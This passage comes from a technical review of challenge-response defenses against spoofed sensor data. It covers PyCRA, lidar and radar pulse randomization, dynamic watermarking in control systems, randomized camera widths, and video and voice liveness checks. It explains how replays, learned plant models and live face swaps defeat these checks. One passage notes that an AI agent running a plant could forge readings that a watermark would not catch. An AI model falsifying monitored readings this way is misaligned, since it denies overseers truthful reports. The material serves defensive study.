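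PyCRA's own results fit the inequality. At 10,000 readings a second, where the interval is 100 microseconds, accurate detection required a delay of five to seven intervals. At 30,000, it required three to six. If the same ratio held at 200,000 readings a second, an attacker would have to be delayed by about 15 to 35 microseconds to be caught reliably. The result for magnetic encoders may still stand, since strong coils are slow, but the broader claim that the method would carry over to active sensors in general failed.

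Faster sampling helps, but the attacker can buy faster equipment too. Shoukry and colleagues had expected better attack equipment to reduce detection rates, but only within the limits of physics. The KAIST summary suggests combining different types of sensors, or enclosing the transmitter, receiver and target in a shield that blocks outside signals. A shield might suit a drop counter, but not a car radar, which has to detect objects on the open road.

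### What each silence costs

The sensor takes no measurements during each silent period. In the worked example, its signal takes 30 milliseconds to die away, during which a car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 90 centimeters. The same pause matters little for a water tank whose level changes over minutes.

A sensor that pauses rarely loses few measurements but can miss short attacks. Suppose it pauses at independent random moments, once a second on average. An attack lasting half a second would have about a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) of falling between pauses. At ten pauses a second, that chance drops below 1%, but pauses of 30 milliseconds would take up almost a third of the sensor's time.

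After detecting an attack, the machine also needs a reading it can trust. *Estimation Of Safe Sensor Measurements Of Autonomous System Under Attack* (Dutta, Guo and colleagues, 2017) addresses this for a car that follows another by radar. It combines random silences in the radar's signal with recursive least squares, which fits a model to a stream of data and updates the fit with each new reading. In the standard form, a reading from n steps ago has weight λⁿ, where λ is slightly below 1, so older readings gradually lose influence. The energy received during a silence indicates how much the attacker is adding, and the estimator uses this to correct the readings that follow.

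Kapoor's 2017 master's thesis, *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks*, found that this correction wears off. The true error is visible only during the silence, and the readings that arrive afterwards are false. With λ = 0.98, a reading keeps just 13% of its original weight after 100 steps. In Kapoor's simulations, the estimated distance drifted towards the attacker's false one.

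Kapoor's own method divides the radar signal into several beams that differ in direction and frequency. In each group of beams, one randomly chosen beam at a time goes silent while the others continue to measure. The system lowers its confidence in a group when beams in it look suspicious, and it calculates the distance from the groups that remain. Kapoor compared the methods in a simulation of one car following another. These are the typical errors in the measured distance, in meters (root mean square):

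| Method | No attack | Short attack | Long attack | Sinusoidal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.05 | 10.77 | 16.48 | 11.81 |
| PyCRA | 18.97 | 23.03 | 22.16 | 21.15 |
| Silences with least-squares recovery | 19.35 | 21.29 | 21.18 | 21.29 |
| Random beams | 3.96 | 4.44 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

In the simulation, a radar protected by PyCRA was less accurate with no attacker present than an unprotected radar was during the long attack. Much of this loss of accuracy presumably depends on how long the simulated pauses were. Kapoor blames a long learning phase for the high error of the least-squares method, and Shoukry and colleagues intended their pauses to last only milliseconds.

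The random-beam system also detected constant attacks sooner. Its alarm was on for 96% of the long attack, compared with 85% for the other two protected systems. Against the sinusoidal attack, all three scored 62.5%, although Kapoor writes that the new method did better in every case. Kapoor tested the method only in simulation. It needs a radar that can form several beams, and it fails if the attacker can falsify every group.

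### Random pulses without a pause

An active sensor can also vary its pulses without stopping. Some lidars randomize the timing of their pulses. Others send pairs of pulses separated by a random interval and accept only echoes with the same interval. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), engineers introduced such features to prevent lidars from interfering with one another. How well these features work against a deliberate attacker depends on the attacker's goal.

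An attacker normally has to know when the lidar fired to make a false object appear at a chosen distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack of this kind that makes a robot misjudge its own position, and recommends lidars with random pulses as an effective defense. It also mentions relaying as a direction for future attacks, which would not require knowing the lidar's timing.

An attacker can erase a real pedestrian from the lidar's map by flooding the receiver with rapid pulses that drown out the genuine echo. Random pulses are much less useful against this attack. *Neural Reconstruction* cites earlier research in which neither random timing nor pulse pairs prevented lidars from missing pedestrians. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks Against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive version that can remove objects even when the lidar checks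 its pulse intervals. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks on industry-grade object detectors succeed more than 35% of the time despite random timing.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, responded to flooding by randomizing the strength of the pulses as well. They explain that when false pulses arrive fast enough, some pair will have nearly the right interval by chance. Their lidar chip therefore gives each pair of pulses a random interval Δt and a random amplitude ratio r, and it accepts a received pair only if

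|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε,

where Δt̂ and r̂ are the measured values and τ and ε are tolerances. Distance and a dark target weaken both pulses by the same factor, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio as long as the receiver is not saturated.

In their test, a pedestrian stood 40 meters from the lidar while a second device flooded the lidar with pulses. The lidar lost every measurement without the new check, but 73% were correct with it. When there was no attack, all of them were correct. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the amplitude check to the recorded data afterwards, rather than running the complete system. They tested only one flooding attack, indoors, and the attacker did not try to match the amplitude ratio. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defenses.

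Radar engineers have used similar techniques for longer. The 2025 survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* describes methods that change the waveform from pulse to pulse in a way known only to the radar. A jammer that replays a recorded pulse during a later one therefore returns the wrong waveform. These methods can reduce coherence, the consistency between pulses that lets a radar combine successive echoes.

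Researchers often evaluate random radar signals against problems milder than deliberate spoofing. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) calculates how well random frequency changes protect car radars from accidental interference. *A Secure ISAC Waveform Design Framework via Random Frequency and PRI Agility* (2025) randomizes the times and frequencies of pulses to hinder an eavesdropper who receives signals but doesn't send any. Neither result shows what would happen if someone sent back altered echoes. *Next-Generation MIMO Transceivers for Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2025), a review, does address deliberate spoofing. It recommends random waveforms and secret beam directions because they make the signal harder to copy and the radar harder to target.

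### A false echo as the challenge

All these defenses protect the signal in the air, but an intruder can instead alter readings on the network. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) proposed a challenge for this case in *NoiSense*, building on their method of recognizing sensors by their noise. Small manufacturing differences make each sensor's readings fluctuate slightly differently, even when the water in a tank is still. A program calculates eight statistics from about two minutes of readings, including their spread and the frequencies they contain, and compares them with the fingerprint recorded earlier for that sensor.

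Across 44 sensors, the program identified the right one with 90% to 99% accuracy, depending on the type of sensor. The fingerprints of the level sensors in a water-treatment testbed remained usable for six months. The program also detected false ultrasonic echoes more than 99% of the time, because a sound from a different transmitter changes the noise. But it cannot detect a replay of genuine earlier readings, because they contain the same sensor's noise.

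To catch replays, Ahmed and colleagues proposed sending such a false echo on purpose. A second ultrasonic device floats on a buoy in the tank. At a random time t, for a random period δ, it responds to the level sensor's pulses with an echo that corresponds to nearly the correct distance. The reported level hardly changes, so the pumps keep working normally, but the noise takes on a pattern that the program has learned to recognize and that a replay would lack.

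A more capable intruder might imitate the new pattern live, but would first have to notice it. If noticing takes a time Δ, the imitation starts and ends Δ late, at t + Δ and t + δ + Δ, and this delay reveals the intruder. Ahmed and colleagues estimate Δ at about one minute.

They did not build or test this protocol, and its weakest part is the estimate, because it reflects how much data their own program needs. The shortest blocks they tried lasted 60 seconds and still allowed about 95% accuracy for 20 small sensors, so the experiments don't rule out a faster method. The intruder might also already know the buoy's pattern and only need to detect when it begins.

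The proposal covers a gap in PyCRA, because the challenge should be visible in the data the Verifier receives, even after several programs have handled that data. It also avoids pauses in measurement, but adds a small deliberate error to the readings. The Verifier would have to trust the buoy and keep its schedule secret from whoever runs the tank.

Ordinary cameras and thermometers are passive sensors, so they emit no signal of their own to interrupt. Shoukry and colleagues thought such sensors could do little against a false signal in the air, but later researchers have found some options. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) mentions several methods that embed a secret pattern in a sensor's signal and then check whether the pattern is intact.

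## Random commands to machines and cameras

A flow meter or a camera may have no signal of its own to interrupt, but the machine it monitors usually has a motor that can be given random commands. If a pump speeds up slightly at a random moment, the flow downstream should change too, and a recording from last week will not show that change. Control engineers have studied such commands since 2009, mainly to protect factories, utilities and vehicles from intruders. A recording that fools control-room operators would also fool an AI agent reading the same instruments.

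The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how it recorded 21 seconds of the plant's sensor values before each attack, then replayed them in a loop. The alarm programs and the operators received normal readings while the centrifuges spun fast enough to break apart.

### How a replay passes the residual test

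Many control systems already compare readings with a model. In the usual linear model, the plant's state x, such as the levels and flows in a water system, changes from one time step to the next according to

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

In these equations, u is the command, y is the reading, w is random disturbance and v is measurement noise. A describes how the state changes on its own, B how commands change it, and C what the sensors measure. A, B and C are ordinary numbers for a plant with one state, one command and one sensor, and matrices for larger plants.

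A Kalman filter predicts each reading from the model and the earlier commands. It corrects its estimate of the state by adding K times the residual, and the controller multiplies the estimate by L to get the next command. A chi-squared test like PyCRA's checks the sum of the squared residuals over the last T readings.

Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, restate a result from 2009, when Mo and Sinopoli worked out which systems this test protects against a replay. The estimator knows the plant only through its readings. When the replay starts, the current estimate differs by some amount ζ from the estimate at the start of the recording. From then on, the estimator receives the same readings as it did then, and after k steps the difference has become

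Mᵏζ, where M = (A + BL)(I − KC)

and I is the identity matrix. If M is unstable, the difference grows until the test raises an alarm. If M is stable, the difference dies away. Suppose M is 0.2 for a water tank and the two estimates start 10 centimeters apart. The gap is 2 centimeters after one step and less than a millimeter after three. From then on the replayed readings produce the same residuals as genuine ones, and no threshold can separate them. According to Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, a replay can stay hidden in this way in a large class of linear systems.

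### A secret disturbance in the command

A physical watermark is a small secret random signal Δu that the controller adds to its normal command u*:

uₖ = uₖ* + Δuₖ.

The estimator includes Δu in its predictions, so residuals for genuine readings stay as small as before. Replayed readings contain the watermark from the day they were recorded, which doesn't match the current watermark used in the predictions.

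If Δu has covariance Q, which describes its strength, the sum of squared residuals from m sensors averages mT without an attack. During a replay, the average approaches

mT + 2T · tr(CᵀP⁻¹CD), where D = Σ MⁱBQBᵀ(Mⁱ)ᵀ, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

P is the covariance of the genuine residuals, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. D measures how far one watermark shifts the estimate. The factor of 2 appears because two unrelated watermarks contribute, the old one in the readings and the new one in the commands.

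The watermark also disturbs the plant. Engineers often measure a controller's performance by a cost J, the long-run average of penalties for straying from the target and for using the motors. The watermark raises J by

ΔJ = tr[(U + BᵀSB)Q],

where U is the penalty on commands and S, a by-product of the controller's design, gives the later cost of disturbing the state. Both the detection gain and the added cost are proportional to Q, so a watermark that is twice as easy to detect in this sense costs twice as much.

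For one sensor and one motor with B = C = 1 and M = 0.2, a watermark with a tenth of the residual's variance adds about 0.21 per reading to the expected sum during a replay. Over 100 readings, the expected sum rises from 100 to 121, but the sum normally varies by about 14 in either direction, so many replays would pass. Over 400 readings, it rises from 400 to 483 with a normal variation of 28, so replays are much easier to detect.

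Taking readings more often helped PyCRA, but it doesn't improve detection by itself. Yaghooti and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of readings, the detection gain shrinks to zero as the interval between readings shrinks to zero, because each reading becomes noisier. Very long intervals also weaken detection by making the control worse, so the best interval is in between. They illustrate this with a simulated hovering drone.

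### Dynamic watermarking

Replaying a recording is a fairly weak way to forge sensor readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a malicious sensor that has the plant's model, the control policy and the noise statistics. Without a watermark, this sensor can simulate the plant instead of measuring it, adding random noise and using the control policy to predict the commands its false readings will cause. Its readings then look exactly like those of a healthy plant.

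Their defense again adds a private random signal to the command, but it tests the readings in two ways. In the simplest case, the plant has one state, which an honest sensor would measure exactly:

x[t+1] = ax[t] + bu[t] + w[t+1], with u[t] = g[t] + e[t].

Here g is the command that the policy prescribes for the reported readings, e is the watermark with variance σₑ², and w is natural disturbance with variance σ_w². Everybody may know these variances, but only the actuator, the device that carries out the command, knows the values of e. For each reported reading z, the actuator calculates the part that the model and the policy leave unexplained:

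s[t+1] = z[t+1] − az[t] − bg[t].

If the readings are genuine, s[t+1] equals be[t] + w[t+1]. The two tests, applied over a long record, are

1. the average of (s[t+1] − be[t])² must equal σ_w²;
2. the average of s[t+1]² must equal b²σₑ² + σ_w².

An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose the natural disturbance and the watermark's effect each have a variance of 1.

| Reported readings | Test 1 (should be 1) | Test 2 (should be 2) |
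|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 | 2 |
| Simulation with normal noise | 2 | 1 |
| Simulation with extra noise, or a replay | 3 | 2 |
| Simulation with no noise | 1 | 0 |

The first test rules out readings that vary by the right amount but don't contain the current watermark. A perfectly smooth simulation passes it by coincidence, because subtracting the watermark from readings with no random variation leaves a signal of the expected size. The second test rules out readings that suppress the natural disturbance in this way.

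Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the reported readings pass both tests, the distortion v that the sensor adds must have zero average power:

(1/T) Σ v²[k] → 0 as T grows.

If the plant is also stable, meaning |a| < 1, the squared difference between the reported and the true state averages zero too. Under suitable conditions, the result extends to plants with many sensors, even if all of them are malicious and cooperate.

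The guarantee requires a linear plant with known parameters, Gaussian noise, a secure network, and an actuator that adds the watermark honestly and keeps it secret. It also limits only an attack's average power over infinite time. That average is zero for an attack that lasts an hour, so the theorem doesn't exclude one.

When the Prover runs the site, the hardest assumption to meet is that the actuator is honest. Like PyCRA, the method gives a remote Verifier little protection against the operator or an agent that sends the commands. The result would carry over only if the watermark reached the motor without the Prover learning its values.

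### How many readings a test needs

A Verifier has to decide after a limited number of readings. Suppose genuine readings have a correlation of 0.1 with the current watermark, and replayed readings have a true correlation of zero. The correlation measured over n independent replayed readings still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 0.1 to be three standard deviations above zero, 3/√n must equal 0.1, which gives n = 900. That takes 15 minutes at one reading a second, or 45 seconds at 20 readings a second.

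A gap of three standard deviations doesn't cleanly separate replays from genuine records, because the correlation in genuine readings also varies. If the Verifier accepts anything above 0.05, about 7% of replays pass and about 7% of genuine records fail. Reducing both error rates to roughly 0.1% takes 3,600 readings. Doubling the watermark's amplitude would cut the original 900 readings to about 230, but it would quadruple Q and therefore the added cost ΔJ.

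The test also averages over the whole period, so an attacker who falsifies one minute out of 15 leaves most of the correlation intact. A long test is therefore better for verifying a lasting condition, such as a pump running normally all morning, than a brief event.

### Tests on a robot and a small vehicle

Much of this research consists of proofs and simulations, but in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), Porter, Joshi and colleagues tested dynamic watermarking on a wheeled Segway robot. They compared it with three detectors that examine only the residual, including the chi-squared test. Only dynamic watermarking detected an attack that produced false residuals with the same distribution as genuine ones.

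The robot drove down a 16-meter hallway 40 times without a watermark and then 40 times with one. The average location error rose from 2.6 to 5.1 centimeters. Porter and colleagues call the loss of performance imperceptible, which is fair for a robot in a hallway. A robot arm that fits parts together would probably need a much weaker watermark, so its tests would take longer.

The Segway moved in a straight line at constant speed, so a model with fixed A, B and C worked well. A vehicle that turns and brakes needs a model that changes over time, and its residuals naturally spread more at some moments than at others. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019), Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues therefore scaled each residual by its expected spread at that step. They proved that their tests detect persistent replays and confirmed this in a simulation,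 but the method required every command to affect the readings within one step.

A few months later, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, removed this restriction by comparing the residual with the watermark from several steps earlier. The estimator already accounts for the watermark, so genuine residuals should be uncorrelated with it. They also corrected for the correlation between successive residuals, which had caused irregular jumps in the test result.

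The researchers tested the method on a rover one-tenth the size of a car, which drove around a 38.8-meter track at up to 1.8 meters per second. After 15 seconds, the attack replaced the rover's measurements with those from an earlier lap, blending the two over 0.15 seconds to hide the transition. In 20 attacked laps, the test statistic rose above the alarm threshold and generally stayed there as the replay continued. Each test used 15 time steps, and the threshold allowed a false alarm rate of one in 500. A simulation of a full-size car on a 1,137-meter course gave similar results.

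This window can be much shorter than the 900 readings in the example above because the rover's watermark was strong enough to show up quickly. The test also detects unusually large residuals, which a replay causes when the vehicle is no longer where it was on the recorded lap. But the team first needed 100 normal laps of the same course to learn how the residuals should behave at each point. A robot that does a different job every hour can't provide comparable data, because it doesn't repeat the same run.

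*Resilient Control of Platooning Networked Robotic Systems via Dynamic Watermarking* (2021) describes a method that responds to attacks as well as detecting them. In its simulations of a line of automated vehicles, the method detected both a stealthy and an aggressive attack. The vehicles then stopped relying on messages from one another in time to avoid a crash.

Dynamic watermarking has two other known limits. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) shows that persistent disturbances missing from the model can make the test less accurate. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues note that the method cannot detect "zero-dynamics" attacks, which change the plant without affecting the measurements. At the pumping station, a watermark in the pump's speed may confirm the flow meter's readings but cannot reveal a leak in a pipe that no sensor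 covers.

### Using the watermark sparingly

Attacks are rare, so a permanent watermark usually disturbs the plant when there is no attack to detect. Some designs add it only at intervals, which disturbs the plant less but delays detection. Others avoid the disturbance by adding the watermark to the sensor's readings instead of the commands. The receiver checks and removes it before the controller uses the data. But Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022), in *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that this fails if the attacker takes over the sensor and inserts false data before the watermark is added. The receiver would then accept the false readings because they carry a valid watermark, and a digital signature would have much the same weakness.

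Naha and colleagues add a watermark to commands only when they suspect an attack. After each reading, their detector updates the probability that an attack has begun. If the probability exceeds a lower threshold, the detector adds a watermark to the next command, and if it exceeds a higher one, the detector declares an attack. They designed this policy to minimize the average delay before detection, given limits on false alarms and watermark use.

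A good replay may raise no suspicion before the watermark starts. The policy can still start the watermark because it uses the same chance of an attack beginning at every step, so pₖ rises slowly even when the readings contain no information. If that chance is 0.1% per step and the lower threshold is 10%, pₖ crosses the threshold after about 105 such steps. The watermark then provides evidence that raises or lowers pₖ. The method depends on a reasonable guess about how often attacks start, and Naha and colleagues tested it only in simulations.

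To decide which motors should carry the watermark, Liu and colleagues fix the acceptable loss of performance and look for the Q that makes a replay easiest to detect. The best Q usually has rank one, so the watermark moves all the motors together in one fixed pattern whose strength varies at random. Many plants have no exact model, so Liu and colleagues' algorithm also learns the model's parameters from commands and readings while the plant runs. They prove that it converges to the best watermark.

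More recent designs make similar trade-offs in other machines. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the trade-off between detection and performance to nonlinear plants. In its simulations, optimizing the watermark improved detection at every noise level tested. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to adjust the watermark for industrial machine tool controllers.

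### Random settings for a camera

In some cars, cameras send video over an internal network to a driver-assistance computer. An intruder on that network could insert a picture of a stop sign and make the car brake, perhaps to steal its cargo. To protect against this, Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, send the camera random commands that change the width of the image it returns, which it can do without moving anything.

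They first tried detectors that only analyze the video and its accompanying data. These caught crude forgeries, such as a single repeated image. But when the intruder only added a small stop sign to the previous genuine frame, the two video detectors they tested did no better than chance on a large public collection of driving videos.

Their alternative asks the camera for a random width before every frame and checks whether the returned frame has that width. With b random bits per frame, there are 2ᵇ possible widths, each two pixels narrower than the last. Three bits give eight widths between 1,922 and 1,936 pixels, a difference that a person watching the video would hardly notice. The camera sometimes obeys one frame late, so the detector accepts either of the last two requested widths. A forged frame of constant width should therefore fail with probability

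(1 − 1/2ᵇ)².

Peri and Wool installed the system in a Kia Niro, drove it through a city and on highways by day and night, and injected complete false frames. Combining all driving conditions gives these results:

| Random bits per frame | Forged frames | Expected detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,764 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 1,067 | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 1,040 | 77% | 73% |

Peri and Wool describe the agreement as close, but every measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, especially with one or two bits. Even with three bits, about a quarter of single forged frames pass.

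A car needs to see the stop sign for at least 2.58 seconds before it comes to a halt, or 52 frames in a row at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest undetected sequence corresponded to 0.2 seconds, though the team recorded at only five frames a second and converted the result. A Verifier who examines one photograph would not have a long sequence to check. With ten frames and the measured rate for three bits, a forger who guesses would pass about twice in a million attempts. This assumes that the frames are independent, which is only roughly true because each request counts for two frames.

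If the forgery covers only part of a frame, the frame has the correct overall width, but the inserted rows don't fit it, so the false sign becomes slanted and may change color. An object detector usually failed to recognize the sign. The longest successful sequences lasted 0.15 seconds.

Peri and Wool calculate that with one random bit, an attacker would wait about 15 million years on average for 52 successful frames. That figure is for partial forgeries, which must match the width exactly. A complete forged frame may match either of two requests, and the same formula then gives an average wait of about a week.

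All these results assume an attacker who can change the video but cannot read the commands to the camera, and who is too slow to alter the current frame before it is due. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could defeat the defense by listening for the requested width and choosing from a set of images prepared in advance. They consider an encrypted and authenticated connection a more complete solution, but much more complex to add to existing cars.

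The width of a frame also doesn't depend on the scene. A correct width suggests that the frame came from a device that received the command, but any picture of a closed valve can have the right width. Changing the exposure time or the gain, which controls the sensor's sensitivity, would change the picture itself. Peri and Wool suggest randomizing these settings but leave the tests to future work, and they note that a change in brightness is harder to verify than a change in width. Turning the camera would be a stronger test of place because a forger would need to know what lies beside the valve, but their experiments didn't include moving cameras.

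### When the attacker can read the command

Reading the command defeats watermarks on machines for the same reason. An attacker who knows how a plant behaves and sees the full command, including the watermark, can calculate the readings that the command should produce. The attacker needs both kinds of information. Satchidanandan and Kumar's sensor has a perfect model of the plant but still fails without the watermark's values, and an attacker who sees the command but has no idea how the plant will respond can't calculate the readings.

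*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) studies how long that second protection lasts. The attacker sees all commands and readings but doesn't know the plant's parameters. It estimates the parameters by watching normal operation for L steps, then sabotages the plant while sending the controller simulated readings that respond to every command, including the watermark.

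For a plant with one state, the attacker has to estimate a single number, a. If its estimate is â, the variance of the unexplained part of the readings settles at

Var(w) + (â − a)²/β,

where 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings. If the controller tolerates a deviation of up to δ, the attack passes a sufficiently long test whenever |â − a| is less than √(δβ). Khojasteh and colleagues prove that even a standard estimation method succeeds with a probability of at least

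1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

With δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, values from one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 30% after 20 steps, 85% after 50 and 99% after 100. In a simulation with other values, an attacker who had watched for eight steps succeeded more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. Real plants have more unknown parameters, which would presumably take longer to learn.

They also prove an upper limit for any method of learning. If the attacker initially knows only that a lies between −R and R, and the observed commands and readings reveal I bits of information about it, the probability of success is at most

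(I + 1)/log₂(R/√(δβ)).

The formula confirms that an attacker needs information about the plant, but the limit it gives can be loose. With R = 0.9 and the same δ and β, the limit is a 69% success rate even when I is zero.

Khojasteh and colleagues instead add the random signal during normal operation to make the plant harder for an attacker to learn, so the signal doesn't need to be secret. In their simulations, a stronger signal lowered the attacker's success rate after any given learning time. But the rate still rose as the attacker kept watching, and the two signals they compared were three and four times as large as the plant's natural disturbances, which is more than many machines could tolerate. Some strong signals can help the attacker, because a plant that moves more reveals more about how it responds. Khojasteh and colleagues derive a condition that avoids this by their measure,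 and one signal that met it lowered the success rate but worsened control performance.

An agent that has run a pumping station for months would have an advantage over this attacker, because it issues the commands itself and has far more than 100 readings to learn from. Liu and colleagues' algorithm learns a plant's parameters from the same kind of data, for the defender's use. Their watermark could still expose an outsider who replays old readings, but probably not an agent that knows the final command and can replace the readings.

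Another response, called a moving target defense, is to keep changing what the attacker has to learn. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues describe versions that switch between redundant sensors, alter the control strategy, or change the plant's dynamics. Switching sensors works well against an attacker who controls only a few of them. Changing the dynamics can expose every type of attack they discuss, including the zero-dynamics attacks that a watermark misses, but many plants cannot be changed this way. Some designs instead attach an auxiliary system with varying dynamics. Those designs assume that the plant's state is securely known at the plant itself, which a remote Verifier usually cannot take for granted.

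## Liveness checks on camera: requested actions and coded light

A liveness check issues a challenge that changes the scene in front of the camera and looks for the effect in the picture, whereas the random image widths that Peri and Wool requested test the camera without changing the scene. Banks and other companies use liveness checks when they identify customers by video. The Verifier wants to know that a real person is in front of the camera now, and the attacker is usually somebody impersonating the customer. Researchers have tested these checks mostly on faces and voices, so any conclusion about an agent that reports on machinery is an extrapolation.

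The Verifier can ask for an action, such as turning the head, covering an eye or saying a phrase. It can also send light, for example by flashing random colors on the person's screen, and look for the reflection. Either challenge exposes a photograph or an old recording. Requested actions leave a forger more time than light does. People often take seconds to follow an instruction, and some take longer than others, while a reflection appears almost instantly.

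Performing the action correctly proves little if the attacker uses a live face swap, a program that replaces the face in a webcam's video with another person's. When the attacker turns left as requested, the false face turns too. The altered video then reaches the Verifier through a virtual camera, one of the injection points described earlier. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which live swaps passed commercial checks that looked only at movement. Newer checks therefore request actions that a face swap is likely to draw badly, and examine the picture for errors as well as for the action.

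### Actions that a face swap draws badly

An older check, rtCAPTCHA, asked callers to read random words aloud and compared their face and voice with a stored record. It assumed that no attacker could produce the right face and voice in time. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues point out in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) that an attacker can now read the words through a live voice changer. *DF-Captcha* (2022) had already proposed asking callers to do things that deepfake software handles badly, such as pressing on the nose or turning around.

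In *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) tested the approach on video. They filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, including turning the head, covering the face with a hand, pressing a finger into the cheek and shining a flash at the face. They then used three forgery programs to replace each person's face with those of the other 46, producing about 55,800 forged videos.

People who had passed a screening test rated 150 of the clips, and their scores separated forged from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. An automated score reached 0.801, while two existing forgery detectors scored close to chance, at 0.50 and 0.54. Requests to cover the face were the most effective, and requests to change the light were the least effective. When a task involved a hand or another object, the raters often noticed that it vanished behind the false face.

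The automated score combined the loss of image quality with a check that the requested action was visible. A missing action contributed about three times as much to the score as poor image quality. The score compared each forgery with a genuine recording of the same target performing the same task. A bank wouldn't have such a recording of a new customer.

The forgery programs had also not been prepared for the tasks, so Mittal and colleagues trained a stronger version of one for about three weeks on more varied pictures and added a component that separates the face from objects in front of it. This version handled the tasks much better, especially those that covered the face. But when judges saw it attempt four tasks in a row, their average degradation score rose to nearly 90%, and so did the automated score. The test covered only ten identities, and a degradation score does not measure the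 share of forgeries a Verifier would catch.

Longer tests also require more cooperation from genuine users. In a survey, 25 participants were more willing to turn their heads than to stick out their tongues, and they found the most effective tasks only moderately acceptable.

### Voice changers on the telephone

Yasur and colleagues developed the same idea for voice calls and named it D-CAPTCHA. The caller has to make a sound that voice changers are not trained to produce. The response must sound real, complete the requested task, and arrive in time. It must also match the voice heard earlier in the call, so the caller can't turn off the voice changer for the task. Automated detection was 91% to 100% accurate with these requests, depending on the task, and 71% accurate without them.

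*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 audio tasks with 100 participants and 1.6 million forged samples. The ten best tasks raised the AUC of automated detection from 0.560 for ordinary speech to 0.887. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-assisted Tagging of Deepfake Audio Calls using Challenge-Response* (2024), found that results varied widely by task. Speaking with a cupped mouth gave an AUC of 0.97 and whispering 0.92, but clapping while speaking gave only 0.51.

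About a year after Yasur and colleagues published D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks, a newer voice changer made six of them ineffective. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) describes how small, deliberate changes to the audio can also evade the automated checks. Tasks that work against current attack software therefore need retesting when that software changes.

Mittal and colleagues also examined whether people, the machine, or both should make the decision. On a set of difficult samples, human listeners were 72.6% accurate alone and 79.4% accurate when they saw the machine's verdict. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the machine decided the cases listeners were unsure about. The machine alone reached 87.7%, but the researchers accept the lower accuracy of keeping people involved because they think call centers need human control.

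### The Brno experiment with live swaps

GOTCHA's forgeries came from recorded video. Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, instead ran face swaps live and sent them through a virtual camera. They used two public tools: DeepFaceLive, which uses a model trained for one identity, and FaceFusion, which needs only reference photographs.

Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and twelve attacks, six with each tool, for a total of 108 sessions. The attacks impersonated 24 people, whom the team matched to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group to make the swaps more convincing. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then the system requested five, six or nine actions in random order, with a time limit for each. A forgery detector that had not been trained on either tool's output scored the picture throughout.

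The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people held still. When the researchers averaged its scores over all the requested actions in a session, the AUC rose to 0.988. It stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 whichever volunteer they left out, so the result did not depend on any one person.

The results for individual types of action were more mixed. These are the AUCs for one action at a time:

| Requested action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
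|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions combined | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Against FaceFusion, covering the face worked less well than sitting still, although the same kind of request had been the most effective in GOTCHA four years earlier. FaceFusion ran with a mask that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face, which may explain the reversal. Firc and colleagues don't claim that the mask was the cause, because they did not repeat the test with it switched off. The result for covering the face was the only difference from sitting still whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and they did not correct the intervals for making eight comparisons.

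No single type of action came close to 0.988. Much of the improvement probably came from averaging over several stretches of video, and the study did not compare this with an equally long period of sitting still. The result is stronger evidence for a longer test with varied actions than for any particular action.

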